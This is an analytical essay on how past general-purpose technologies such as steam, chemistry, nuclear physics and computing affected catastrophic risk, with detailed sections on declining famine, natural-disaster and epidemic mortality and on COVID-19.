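# Past general-purpose technologies and their effect on aggregate catastrophic risk

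## What a general-purpose technology is and how catastrophic risk is counted

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists introduced the idea to explain growth, but such technologies also change what people die of and how many can die at once. Industrialization, synthetic chemistry, nuclear physics, aviation and computing each prevented some deaths, caused others and made new kinds of disaster possible. Informed people still disagree about whether together they raised or lowered aggregate catastrophic risk, the combined probability of catastrophe from all sources. Interest in the question has grown because AI may be the next general-purpose technology. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks it probably is.

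Some of the disagreement is about facts. A surprising amount of it comes from people counting different things.

### Which technologies qualify

The standard definition comes from a 1995 article by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, quote it, these technologies have "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and are technologically dynamic. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, breaks the idea into three marks:

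- Pervasiveness: the technology affects technical change and productivity in a large number of industries.
- Improvement: it keeps getting better and cheaper.
- Innovation spawning: the industries that use it invent new products and processes because of it.

The third mark is the least obvious. Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power* that factory owners saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production, instead of keeping those that used the most power near the central drive shaft. New uses like this make it more worthwhile to improve the original technology, and the improvements open up more uses. Agrawal and his co-authors distinguish general-purpose technologies from merely useful ones by this feedback loop. Screws don't qualify,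 even though nearly every industry buys them, because all of them use screws for the same purpose, to fasten things together.

Whether a technology counts as general-purpose is a matter of degree. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey say in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that the computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that there is no obvious date when it became one. They also require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. This answers the economic historian Alexander Field, who had offered the felt-tipped pen as an example of a general-purpose innovation of no great importance.

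Steam and computing meet every version of the definition, and chemistry arguably does too. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists chemical engineering, and Rosenberg's *Chemical Engineering as a General Purpose Technology* (2009) is a chapter about it. Ruttan's *The Role of the Public Sector in Technology Development* (2001) includes the chemical industry among six cases, with the synthesis of ammonia for fertilizer as a leading example. But it is hard to say what the technology is, because fertilizers, plastics and pesticides are separate products that share mainly a way of designing chemical plants.

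Whether aviation counts as a general-purpose technology depends on the definition. Bekar and his co-authors offer a narrow definition that requires many uses and a broad one that requires only wide use, and they place the airplane under the broad one. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft as a near miss, observing that armies went through electrification and computerization but that no similar word exists for aircraft engines.

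Nuclear physics fits the definition of a general-purpose technology poorly. Ruttan counts nuclear power as one, most fully in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), but the history in that paper is evidence against the label. American experiments with reactor design were over by the mid-1960s, and the utilities assumed that a reactor was "just another way to boil water." Worries about safety, health and the environment then stopped the expansion of US capacity by the end of the 1970s. Nuclear technology's main civilian product is electricity, which coal and dams also supply, so it has substitutes and lacks the variety of uses the definition requires. Nuclear physics also gave medicine isotopes and radiotherapy, but these seem too specialized to change the conclusion. Ding and Dafoe class nuclear weapons as "relatively narrow", which seems right.

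How widely an economy uses a technology and how many people it can kill are separate properties, so the five cases are a mixed group. A strict definition of a general-purpose technology would exclude nuclear weapons, which dominate the debate about catastrophic risk.

Narrow and general technologies also take effect on different timescales. According to Kishtainy, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity only after 1830, decades into the Industrial Revolution. Ruttan (2008) cites lags of around 40 years for both the dynamo and the computer. The atomic bomb was first used seven years after the uranium atom was split in 1938. A weapon can arrive long before the broad benefits of the science behind it, so the start date of a count affects its result.

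### Three sizes of event

Authors set very different thresholds for a global catastrophe. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives two examples. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would meet the first threshold, but it would have to kill about 40 times as many to meet the second.

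It helps to keep three sizes apart:

- A mass-death event is a single event that kills at least one million people.
- A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within about five years.
- An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The world wars and the 1918 influenza were all mass-death events. History offers perhaps one candidate for a global catastrophe. By the figures in Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, the Black Death may have killed 10% of the people then alive, but historians usually date it from 1346 to 1353, so even this case strains the five-year limit. (The limit is a convention. Its job is to keep slow losses out of the category.)

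The third size has no historical cases, and philosophers still argue about its definition. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* explains that humanity could survive indefinitely and still lose its long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, and what kind of probabilities to use. These disputes matter for ethics but make little difference to a historical count.

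Whether catastrophic risk rose can depend on the size of catastrophe being counted, so an answer should specify the size. Suppose that medicine and better transport cut mass-death events from ten a century to two, while a new weapon raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity from close to zero to 1 in 1,000. The risk of the smaller catastrophes has fallen by 80%, while the risk of the larger one has risen enormously. Extinction risk may have hardly changed, since most people would survive the weapon.

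The first threshold is a number of people, while the second is a share of the population. One million deaths was about one person in 1,600 in 1900, when world population was about 1.6 billion, and is about one in 8,000 now that it is above 8 billion. Population growth alone will push more events over the lower threshold, even if no individual is in more danger than before.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

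Disaster researchers commonly split risk into three factors. Hazard is the chance that a dangerous event of a given strength occurs. Exposure is how many people it can reach, and vulnerability is the share of those reached whom it harms. For deaths, this gives:

expected deaths per year = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If a river has a 1-in-50 chance of a great flood each year, 100,000 people live on its floodplain, and a flood kills 2% of the people it reaches, multiplying the three gives 40 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. A levee lowers the hazard, and radio warnings lower the vulnerability. But if the levee persuades another 100,000 people to move in, exposure doubles and some of the gain is lost. A technology's total effect is the sum of such products over every kind of event it affects. Because a general-purpose technology affects so many kinds, even a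 large fall in flood deaths can't show whether total risk has fallen.

The formula works less well when the danger comes from other people. Enemies, unlike storms, pick out undefended towns, so in war the hazard depends partly on the vulnerability.

Expected deaths also don't show how bad the worst case is. A technology that kills one million people every year and one that carries a 1-in-8,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion both cause one million expected deaths a year. The first is a permanent public health disaster, but the second has a bit more than a 1% chance of ending humanity within a century, with no recovery and no later generations. Someone who cares only about the expected toll among people now alive should be indifferent between the two. Most people aren't, so any estimate of expected deaths should be reported alongside the worst case.

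Worst cases matter even to someone who counts only expected deaths, because disasters tend to have heavy tails, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to account for much of the total harm. A few of the largest wars and epidemics, for example, can account for a large share of all deaths from such events. Human height does not have a heavy tail, since the tallest person in a city adds almost nothing to the residents' combined height. If events ten times as deadly are exactly ten times as rare, then events that kill between 1 and 10 million people cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill between 10 and 100 million, or between 100 million and 1 billion. If the large events are slightly more common than that, the top band causes the most deaths, and it is also the band that a short record is most likely to miss. Averages from short records of heavy-tailed events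 are therefore usually too low, and they jump when a very large event occurs.

### Deaths that happened and deaths that could have

Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* replies to Steven Pinker and others who infer from falling violence, poverty and child mortality that the world is getting better. The essay accepts the figures (child mortality fell from 43% to 4% in two centuries) but argues that they describe only one of many histories that could have occurred. In November 1939, for example, fog led Hitler to finish a speech in Munich early, at 9:07 p.m., and at 9:20 a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Small accidents like this could have changed the course of the century. The range of possible outcomes was narrower in the 17th century, when no version of the Thirty Years' War could have endangered the species. Modern technology widened that range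 by making both better and worse outcomes possible.

This seems correct, but it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcomes were. A possible disaster deserves a lot of weight if its probability was one in three, but little if it was one in a billion. The essay also draws history as a bell curve for simplicity. Bell curves have thin tails, so if anything the argument is stronger than the drawing suggests.

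A technology can raise expected deaths even if its record so far shows only lives saved. Suppose a hypothetical technology saves one million lives every year but also adds a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills two billion people. The added risk amounts to two million expected deaths a year, a net increase of one million after subtracting the lives saved. The chance of getting through 80 years, roughly the time since 1945, without the catastrophe is 0.999^80, or about 92%. In that case, the record would show 80 million lives saved and none lost.

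Changing only the yearly chance of the catastrophe gives the following:

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Net change in expected deaths per year | Chance of 80 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 fewer | 99.2% |
| 1 in 2,000 | none | 96.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million more | 92.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 19 million more | 44.8% |

The technology in the first row is clearly beneficial and the one in the third row is clearly harmful, but both will very probably go 80 years without a catastrophe. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely would, after seeing no catastrophe in that time, give the beneficial one a probability of about 52%. At the usual 95% standard, that record rules out yearly chances worse than about 1 in 27, but ruling out 1 in 1,000 would take some 3,000 years. These calculations use a constant hazard rate, which is the probability per year that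 the event occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Most of the evidence about rare disasters therefore has to come from models of how they would unfold and from near misses, which are incidents that could plausibly have led to catastrophe but did not.

### The world without the technology

The "lives saved" in the example also depend on an implicit comparison between 1900 as it was and 1900 as it would have been without steam. Comparing 1900 with 1800 instead would credit steam with everything else that changed in between. Nobody can observe a 1900 without steam, and historians often distrust such counterfactuals, with some reason, but any claim that a technology saved lives relies on one.

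Bekar and his co-authors imagine a world without electricity, where people use the next best substitutes. Semaphore and a fast mail service could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the Internet or high-speed electronic computers. When a narrow invention is removed, substitutes often make up for most of the loss, so its net effect is modest and fairly easy to guess. Removing a general-purpose technology eliminates so much else that the resulting world is hard to describe, and the deaths in it are even harder to count.

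Technologies also depend on one another. The first program on ENIAC, the US Army-funded electronic computer of 1946, simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, according to Ruttan (2006). If the bomb needed both nuclear physics and computing, removing either would have prevented or delayed it. Adding up separate estimates of each technology's effect would then count that danger twice, so the sum for five technologies would not give their combined effect.

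### Chronic harm

Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and air pollution kills several million. These are among the largest harms of industrial technology, but they are not catastrophes at any of the three sizes. Road deaths come from a huge number of separate crashes that do not cause one another, so last year's total is a good forecast of this year's, whereas deaths from a great war cannot be forecast this way.

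Chronic deaths count toward total expected deaths but not toward the probability of catastrophe. If cleaner air saved a million people a year, total deaths would fall, but the chance of a nuclear war would not change. Similarly, treating a century of steady, predictable smog deaths as a catastrophe would wrongly make industrialization look like a source of sudden disaster. Some technologies affect both measures. Soot from a coal plant kills a few people every year, while the plant's carbon dioxide slightly changes the odds of much larger events, such as harvests failing in several regions at once.

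## Why famines and natural disasters kill fewer people than they did

According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Average annual deaths fell from 1.3 million to about 170,000. World population averaged roughly 2 billion in the first period and nearly 6 billion in the second, so a person's yearly chance of dying in a famine dropped about twentyfold.

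China's famine of 1958–62, which followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, accounts for about a quarter of the earlier total. Without it, the earlier period still averages about a million deaths a year, so the decline does not depend on one event. Deaths from natural disasters have also fallen, but the data are worse, and a large part of that decline comes from the same famines, which are also included in the disaster data.

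### Smaller famines, but nearly as many

The number of new famines has changed much less. There were about five a decade until the middle of the 20th century, and there have been about four a decade since. These figures count only "great famines", which kill at least 100,000 people. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025) explain in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* that a threshold of 10,000 deaths would make the list many times longer, and that they would probably miss many of the older cases. The higher threshold keeps some of the most severe famines off the main list, including the one in what is now Namibia, where German forces starved the Herero and Nama in 1904. Between 40,000 and 80,000 people died, more than half the population.

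A fixed threshold also makes the frequency look more stable than it was, since population growth alone means more famines exceed it. Records from the 19th century are also sparse, especially for sub-Saharan Africa, so the early count is probably too low. De Waal and his co-authors say that the number of famines has fallen over the past century, while the foundation's summary describes it as fairly stable. Either description is defensible, since the count fell from five a decade to four.

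The death tolls are rough. Some come from colonial administrators' crude counts and others from modern sample surveys. Credible estimates for the famine in Biafra, during Nigeria's civil war of the late 1960s, range from 600,000 to 2 million deaths. Errors of that size could change the ranking of the worst famines, but they could hardly produce a sevenfold fall in average yearly deaths.

### What made famines less deadly

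Railways and roads save the most lives when a harvest fails in one region and another has food to spare. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) compares two famines in northern China that began under similar weather. The famine in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people, and the one in the 1920s killed half a million. One important difference was that new transport links let relief arrive quickly in the 1920s. The protection was uneven, though, and de Waal and colleagues put the death toll of another famine, in north-western China around 1929, at about 10 million.

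When a local shortage raises the price of grain, traders can bring more in without anyone organizing it. This sometimes fails badly. The economist Amartya Sen argued that in Bengal in 1943, hoarding and panic buying turned a moderate shortfall of rice into an extreme shortage in the markets. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared although production had not dropped much. People without money can also starve where there is enough food, so rising incomes matter, as do the larger harvests that synthetic fertilizer helped produce.

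Relief agencies now get earlier notice of food crises from monitoring networks such as the Famine Early Warning System. Where a poor harvest is the main problem, as in Niger in 2005, relief tends to prevent a marked rise in deaths. Basic medicine, clean water and vaccines lower the toll further, even when food is just as short, because famines kill through disease as well as hunger. Hungry people leave home, crowd together, drink dirty water and miss vaccinations. Children under five usually account for half to two-thirds of the excess deaths.

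Whether these advances reach people depends on politics. Sen observed that no functioning multiparty democracy had ever had a famine, and he thought elections and a free press forced governments to act. There are exceptions, depending on how one defines "democracy" and "famine", but the pattern is strong. Several of the worst famines in history happened in the 20th century, under totalitarian governments or during wars, while most of the world was becoming safer from hunger.

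Almost all these defenses work by getting food, money or medicine to people after something has gone wrong. They can't do much against an army that wants to keep food out. This is probably why famines still start nearly as often but kill far fewer people. Wars still cause famines, but a drought in a country at peace now rarely does.

De Waal goes further, arguing that the future of famine depends largely on war. War accompanied most of the famines in the foundation's list, and drought rarely caused one without war or bad policy. He and his co-authors reject the idea that growing more food, making it cheaper or sending more aid is the way to prevent famine. His view seems too strong as an account of the past. If war accompanied most famines throughout the 150 years, war alone can't explain why the later ones killed so many fewer people, and the comparison in northern China suggests that transport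 and relief explain part of the decline. His view is more convincing as a forecast, since most remaining famines are ones that a good harvest would not end.

The 2020s fit the forecast. The World Peace Foundation finds about as many famine deaths in the latest five years of its series as in all of 1990–2000, and it expects the toll to rise in the second half of the decade, with a famine under way in Sudan. Firm figures are scarce. De Waal and his co-authors say that epidemiologists have had to piece together death tolls from very little data in Ethiopia, Sudan and Yemen, and that, as a rule of thumb, data get worse as an emergency becomes more severe. In May 2025 they placed Gaza below the threshold of 100,000 deaths, which would be one in twenty of its population of about two million.

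Recent famines have been small by older standards. All the great famines since 1990 together killed an estimated 3 to 5 million people, fewer than the 1870s famine in northern China did alone.

### Disaster deaths since the 1920s

Most figures on natural disasters come from EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium have run since 1988. The database includes events that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (Gresser, 2023) gives yearly averages for several decades. The Watchers (2020) reports United Nations totals for two longer periods, and the figure for 2025 is from EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026).

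| Period | Average deaths per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | Gresser |
| 1970s | 99,000 | Gresser |
| 1980–1999 | about 60,000 | The Watchers |
| 2000–2019 | about 62,000 | The Watchers |
| 2010s alone | 45,000 | Gresser |
| 2025 | 16,607 so far | EM-DAT |

Most of the fall in deaths came before 1980. The yearly toll was about the same in 1980–1999 and 2000–2019, although world population was about a third larger in the second period. Earthquakes are one reason the total did not drop. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Haiti earthquake of 2010 each killed hundreds of thousands of people. Deaths from weather-related disasters fell over the same years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Weather-related disasters increase over past 50 years* gives an average of 170 deaths a day in the 1970s and 1980s, 90 in the 1990s and 40 in the 2010s.

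One disaster can account for most of a fall in deaths between decades. AFP's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up* (2026) reports that storms killed 184,237 people in the decade before 2015 and 36,652 in 2015–2025. Our World in Data's *A century of global deaths from disasters* (2022) attributes 138,366 deaths to the cyclone that struck Myanmar in 2008. Excluding that cyclone, storm deaths fell from about 46,000 to about 37,000.

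A bigger problem with the figure for the 1920s is that droughts and the famines that followed them account for 472,400 of its 524,000 deaths a year. The famine record covers the same kind of deaths, so adding the two records would count many people twice. EM-DAT now includes very few such deaths because its compilers usually treat starvation as an indirect effect of drought. Gresser's figures for the 2010s include about 2,000 drought deaths a year worldwide, or some 20,000 over the decade, but the World Peace Foundation puts the toll of Somalia's 2011 famine alone at 260,000.

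A fairer comparison leaves drought out of both decades. Other natural disasters killed about 52,000 people a year in the 1920s and 43,000 a year in the 2010s. Population more than tripled in between, so the death rate per person fell by roughly three-quarters. That is smaller than the fall of more than 90% that Gresser and Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters* report for all disasters together.

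The true improvement may be larger, because the early records are incomplete. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* explains that researchers reconstructed the older entries afterwards and found mainly the large events. Many small disasters of the 1920s, and the deaths they caused, are missing, so the past looks safer than it was. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 from any trend analysis. A century-long comparison has to use that data, so the early figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

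Even recent death counts are unreliable, because they can leave out many heat deaths. EM-DAT's *A Hot and Stormy Year* (2025) first put the total for 2024 at 16,753. *The 2024 Emergency Events Database Archive* (2026) raised it to 89,030, including 62,557 from a single estimate of heat deaths in Europe. (The archive also covers more disasters, 604 instead of 393.) The count for 2025 will probably rise too, since it does not yet include a provisional estimate of 16,469 heat deaths in European cities that summer. For the first half of 2026, Munich Re's *Natural disasters in the first half of 2026* (2026) lists 8,200 deaths, 5,500 of them from an earthquake in Venezuela, but another reinsurer, Swiss Re (2026), reports preliminary estimates of more than 20,000 excess deaths from one heatwave in Europe that June.

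Heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa hardly appear in EM-DAT. The Lancet Countdown, a group that monitors climate and health, estimates that heat killed 546,000 people a year worldwide in 2012–2021, up 63% from the 1990s, according to AFP. If this is right, heat kills several times as many people a year as all the disasters recorded in EM-DAT. Most of these deaths are of a kind that occurs every summer, and many are of old or sick people whose death certificates give another cause, so they resemble chronic harm more than a catastrophe. They are still a reason to doubt that deaths have fallen for every kind of natural hazard.

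### Fewer dangers or better protection

Deaths have probably fallen because people are better protected from hazards, rather than because hazards are milder or fewer people are exposed to them. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024) points out that climate change has probably made heatwaves and heavy rain more frequent, while the population has quadrupled in a century and many people have moved to coastal cities. Two studies have tried to measure the fall in vulnerability directly.

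Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, calculated death rates from 16,412 weather disasters that Munich Re recorded between 1980 and 2016. They drew a circle around the center of each disaster, counted the people inside it from population maps, and divided the deaths by that number. For river and coastal floods, they counted only people on the floodplain. They did not know each disaster's true area, so they repeated the calculation with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 kilometers. They took the median rate for each hazard, year and income group, and averaged those medians over ten-year periods.

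The mortality rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016. The total number of deaths showed no significant trend, because better protection roughly offset the growth in exposure. Most of the improvement came early, and the decline has since leveled off. Poorer countries improved faster, but at the end of the period their rate was still 4.4 times that of richer ones. A circle of the wrong size makes each rate wrong, but it should affect early and late disasters about equally, so the trend is more reliable than the rates. The source data had no deaths from drought, so the study provides no evidence about famine.

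In *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026) matched each of 7,061 disasters from the EM-DAT database to an index of health, education and income in the region it struck. The median fatality rate fell by 69.8% between 1990 and 2020, but in the least developed regions it fell only for floods. For people exposed to a storm, the odds of dying were 8.2 times as high in the least developed regions as in the most developed, with a wide 95% interval of about 2 to 23.

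The share of all exposed people living in the least developed regions fell from over 75% in 1990 to 14% in 2020, largely because India and China developed. Some of the global decline therefore comes from people leaving the worst-protected group, which is a gain but does little for those still in it.

Teber and colleagues also checked whether poor regions had suffered stronger hazards. They found instead that it took more extreme weather to cause a recorded disaster in a developed region. The gap in death rates remained when they compared floods and storms of similar intensity, which is good evidence that protection explains the gap rather than the weather.

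Both studies rely on medians, which are poorly suited to studying catastrophes because a median describes the typical disaster and hardly changes if one storm kills 100,000 people. A median can also fall without anyone becoming safer, as databases record more small disasters with few deaths. *Global-scale river flood vulnerability in the last 50 years* (Tanoue, Hirabayashi and Ikeuchi, 2016) instead divides each year's flood deaths by a modeled number of people exposed. This rate fell significantly between 1960 and 2013 but showed no significant global fall between 1990 and 2010. Vulnerability has almost certainly declined since the 1960s, but the size of the recent decline is much less certain.

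### Bangladesh's cyclones

In 1970 Cyclone Bhola pushed a storm surge over the low, crowded coast of what is now Bangladesh and killed more than 300,000 people, many of whom drowned at home. The storm was strong but not unprecedented. Our World in Data's *Bangladesh has become much more resilient to cyclones, saving many lives* attributes the toll to the lack of any system to detect the storm early, sound an alarm or evacuate people. Cyclones killed 15,000 people in 1985 and 140,000 in 1991. In 2020 Amphan, one of the strongest storms on record in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 people in Bangladesh.

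Comparing 1970 with 2020 exaggerates the improvement. The toll rose ninefold between 1985 and 1991, and the country's defenses can't have worsened that much in six years, so a storm's path and timing evidently matter a great deal. Amphan also killed more people in neighboring West Bengal, 98 by Gresser's count, than in Bangladesh. The long run of low tolls since the 1990s is better evidence of improvement than any one storm.

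Warnings, which now rely on satellites and computer forecasts, give people time to leave before the water arrives. Strictly speaking, this lowers exposure rather than vulnerability. Families on a flat coast with no high ground within reach also need somewhere to go, and raised concrete shelters provide it. Embankments keep smaller surges off villages and fields, although a surge that overtops one still floods the land behind it. Gresser also credits evacuation drills and the mangrove forests that Bangladesh has cultivated to absorb part of a storm's force.

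The evidence is clearest for warnings and evacuation, because their absence explains much of the death toll in 1970. National death tolls can't show how many lives the shelters or embankments saved, since the country built up all these defenses over the same decades. None of them protects property very well, and Amphan still displaced millions of people and caused large economic losses.

### What these defenses have not faced

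Nearly everything that made famines less deadly depends on other places having food to spare. Trains could relieve northern China in the 1920s because there was grain elsewhere, and traders respond to high prices in one district by buying food where it is cheaper. Since 1970, shocks to the food supply have been regional, such as a drought in the Horn of Africa or a war that cut off one country.

The closest thing to a wider test came in the 1870s, when a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world) led to famines that killed tens of millions in China, India and Brazil. The modern food system would probably cope much better with the same weather if harvests elsewhere held up. Our World in Data considers a return of famines on the old scale unlikely, which seems right for regional shocks.

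Trade would help less if harvests failed worldwide, for example in a nuclear winter, because ships and railways would have little surplus to move. Food prices would rise everywhere at once, and governments would have strong reasons to ban exports. Countries that import much of their food, and that trade now protects from their own bad harvests, could be among the first to run short. A famine large enough to count as a global catastrophe would kill over 20 times as many people as the Great Leap Forward famine, even at the foundation's higher estimate of 36 million deaths.

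## Medicine and the changing risk of large epidemics

Famines kill largely through infection, so part of the decline in famine deaths is due to medicine. Medicine has also saved many people who were never short of food. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccines against 14 diseases prevented about 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, including 146 million among children under five. Measles vaccine alone prevented 93.7 million of the deaths.

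Most of these deaths would have come from diseases that were always present, so preventing them is weak evidence about the chance of a rare epidemic that kills tens of millions.

### What limits an outbreak

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if each infects fewer than one. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. If R is 2, ten rounds of infection turn one case into about a thousand. Some defenses lower R, while others make infection less deadly.

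Sanitation blocks the routes by which some germs spread. In 1892 Hamburg's residents drank unfiltered water from the river Elbe, and cholera killed about 8,600 of them. Neighboring Altona drew its water downstream of Hamburg's sewage outlets but filtered it through sand, and largely escaped the epidemic.

Vaccines reduce the number of people a germ can infect. If a vaccine gives full protection and people mix evenly, an outbreak can't grow once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number of people one case infects when no one is immune. The threshold is 80% for a disease with an R of 5, roughly that of smallpox, and about 93% for an R of 15, which is typical of measles.

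Antibiotics mainly reduce the share of patients who die. Untreated bubonic plague kills around half its victims, and prompt treatment cuts this to about a tenth. Antibiotics do not work on viruses, but many people who caught influenza in 1918 then died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics.

Surveillance finds cases early enough for health workers to isolate them. In 2003, surveillance and isolation stopped SARS, a new respiratory disease, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths, without a vaccine or an effective drug. This worked because SARS patients were most infectious after they became visibly ill.

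### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected, and perhaps 300 million people in the 20th century. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected against smallpox. Vaccination eliminated smallpox from Europe and North America by the 1950s, but there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its global campaign in 1967.

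The smallpox eradication campaign had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a cheap forked needle that almost anyone could learn to use. It first planned to vaccinate at least 80% of every population. That target was hard to reach in poor countries, and in crowded countries the virus could keep spreading among unvaccinated people even when the target was met.

In late 1966, a team in eastern Nigeria without enough smallpox vaccine for everyone found a better method, which was to look for cases and vaccinate the people around each one. The outbreak ended although much of the population remained unvaccinated. Smallpox spreads fairly slowly, and vaccination within a few days of exposure usually prevents the disease or makes it milder, so a team that arrived quickly could contain an outbreak. Health workers then used the method across Africa and South Asia, searching house to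 house and paying rewards for reports of new cases. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication because it had no animal host that could reintroduce it, its rash made nearly every case visible, and survivors were immune for life. Influenza has none of these traits. Smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated, so it is a poor guide to what medicine can do about a new virus.

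The eradication of smallpox also created a new vulnerability. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no immunity, and the United States and Russia still hold stocks of the virus.

### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a list of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate how often very large ones occur. It measures each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population when the epidemic began. The influenza of 1918–20 killed about 32 million people over three years in a world of just under 1.9 billion, or 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Other estimates of its death toll range from 20 million to 100 million. Death tolls were available for 182 of the epidemics, and the other 213 were small or presumably small.

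Marani and colleagues then estimated the number of new epidemics per year and the severity of epidemics separately. The yearly number varied ninefold over the period, so they calculated it for 20-year windows. For severity they fitted a single curve to the whole period. For rare events, the calculation is approximately:

yearly chance of an epidemic of intensity *i* or worse = new epidemics per year × share of epidemics that reach *i*

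Among severe epidemics, the share exceeding intensity *i* falls in proportion to *i*^−0.71, so epidemics ten times as intense are only about five times as rare. This tail is heavy enough that each tenfold band of intensity contributes about twice as many deaths in the long run as the band below it, provided that intense epidemics last about as long as mild ones. If the curve continued without limit, the average intensity would be infinite. The true average is finite because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, but it depends heavily on where the curve stops, and 345 years of records aren't enough to determine that point.

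The fitted curve gives an epidemic roughly a 1-in-290 chance of matching the intensity of the 1918 influenza pandemic. The mean wait for such an event was 181 years at the time, which implies about 1.6 new epidemics a year. At the 2000–2019 rate, the mean wait is 877 years (95% interval 730–1,081), which implies about one new epidemic every three years. Research found that emerging diseases appeared increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change. If that trend tripled the number of epidemics, the mean wait would drop to 292 years.

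These figures include a correction that the journal published as *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The original waits were roughly half as long:

| Rate of new epidemics | Original mean wait | Corrected mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| 2000–2019 | 400 years | 877 years |
| Three times the 2000–2019 rate | 127 years | 292 years |

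The correction also lowered the estimated chance of living through a pandemic as bad as an uncontrolled COVID-19 from 38% to 17% over a 100-year life. The opening statement of the corrected article still gives the figure as 38%.

The wait lengthened from 181 to 877 years entirely because the count of outbreaks was lower, so the change is not evidence of better treatment. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective drugs had ended, so they fitted the severity curve only to epidemics before 1945. They then applied the same curve to the present. In their model, a new influenza like that of 1918 would kill the same share of humanity today as it did then, as if antibiotics and intensive care did not exist.

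Prevention may explain some of that lower count, since clean water stops cholera epidemics before they begin. Changes in record-keeping may also matter, although Marani and colleagues think these mostly affect the early centuries. Oddly, epidemics became rarer while emerging diseases became more common. Perhaps more germs now infect people but fewer spread widely. That would be a success for public health, though this dataset can't confirm it.

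They also left out epidemics that were still active, including HIV and COVID-19. HIV has killed more than 40 million people, more than their figure for the 1918 influenza. But those deaths were spread over four decades, so HIV's intensity is low and including it would barely change the estimated odds of another epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza.

Extending the curve to a global catastrophe means going well beyond the data. At the recent rate of outbreaks, the extended curve gives an average wait of about 2,000 years for an epidemic intense enough to kill a tenth of humanity in five years, and nearly 7,000 years for one intense enough to do so in a single year. I would treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

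### COVID-19 as a test of modern defenses

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 22.1 million excess deaths in 2020–2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that reported counts miss people who died without a test. The excess also includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care.

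Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of humanity, compared with 1.7% for the 1918–20 influenza by the figures above. Using only the deaths reported up to mid-2021, Marani and colleagues calculated that a pandemic of Covid-19's intensity would occur on average once every 129 years. WHO's estimate of deaths roughly doubles that intensity, which raises the average interval on the same curve to about 220 years.

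Surveillance did not contain COVID-19 as it had contained SARS, largely because people could pass on the virus before they felt ill. Air travel also spread it quickly. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) note in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* that regulators authorized the first vaccines within 12 months of the virus's identification, a process that usually takes a decade or more. They put the cost of development and delivery at $79.4 billion.

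The deadliest year of the COVID-19 pandemic was 2021, when vaccines already existed. WHO estimates 10.4 million excess deaths that year, many of them from the more lethal Delta variant. By December 2021, more than half the world's population had received at least one dose, but under 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated.

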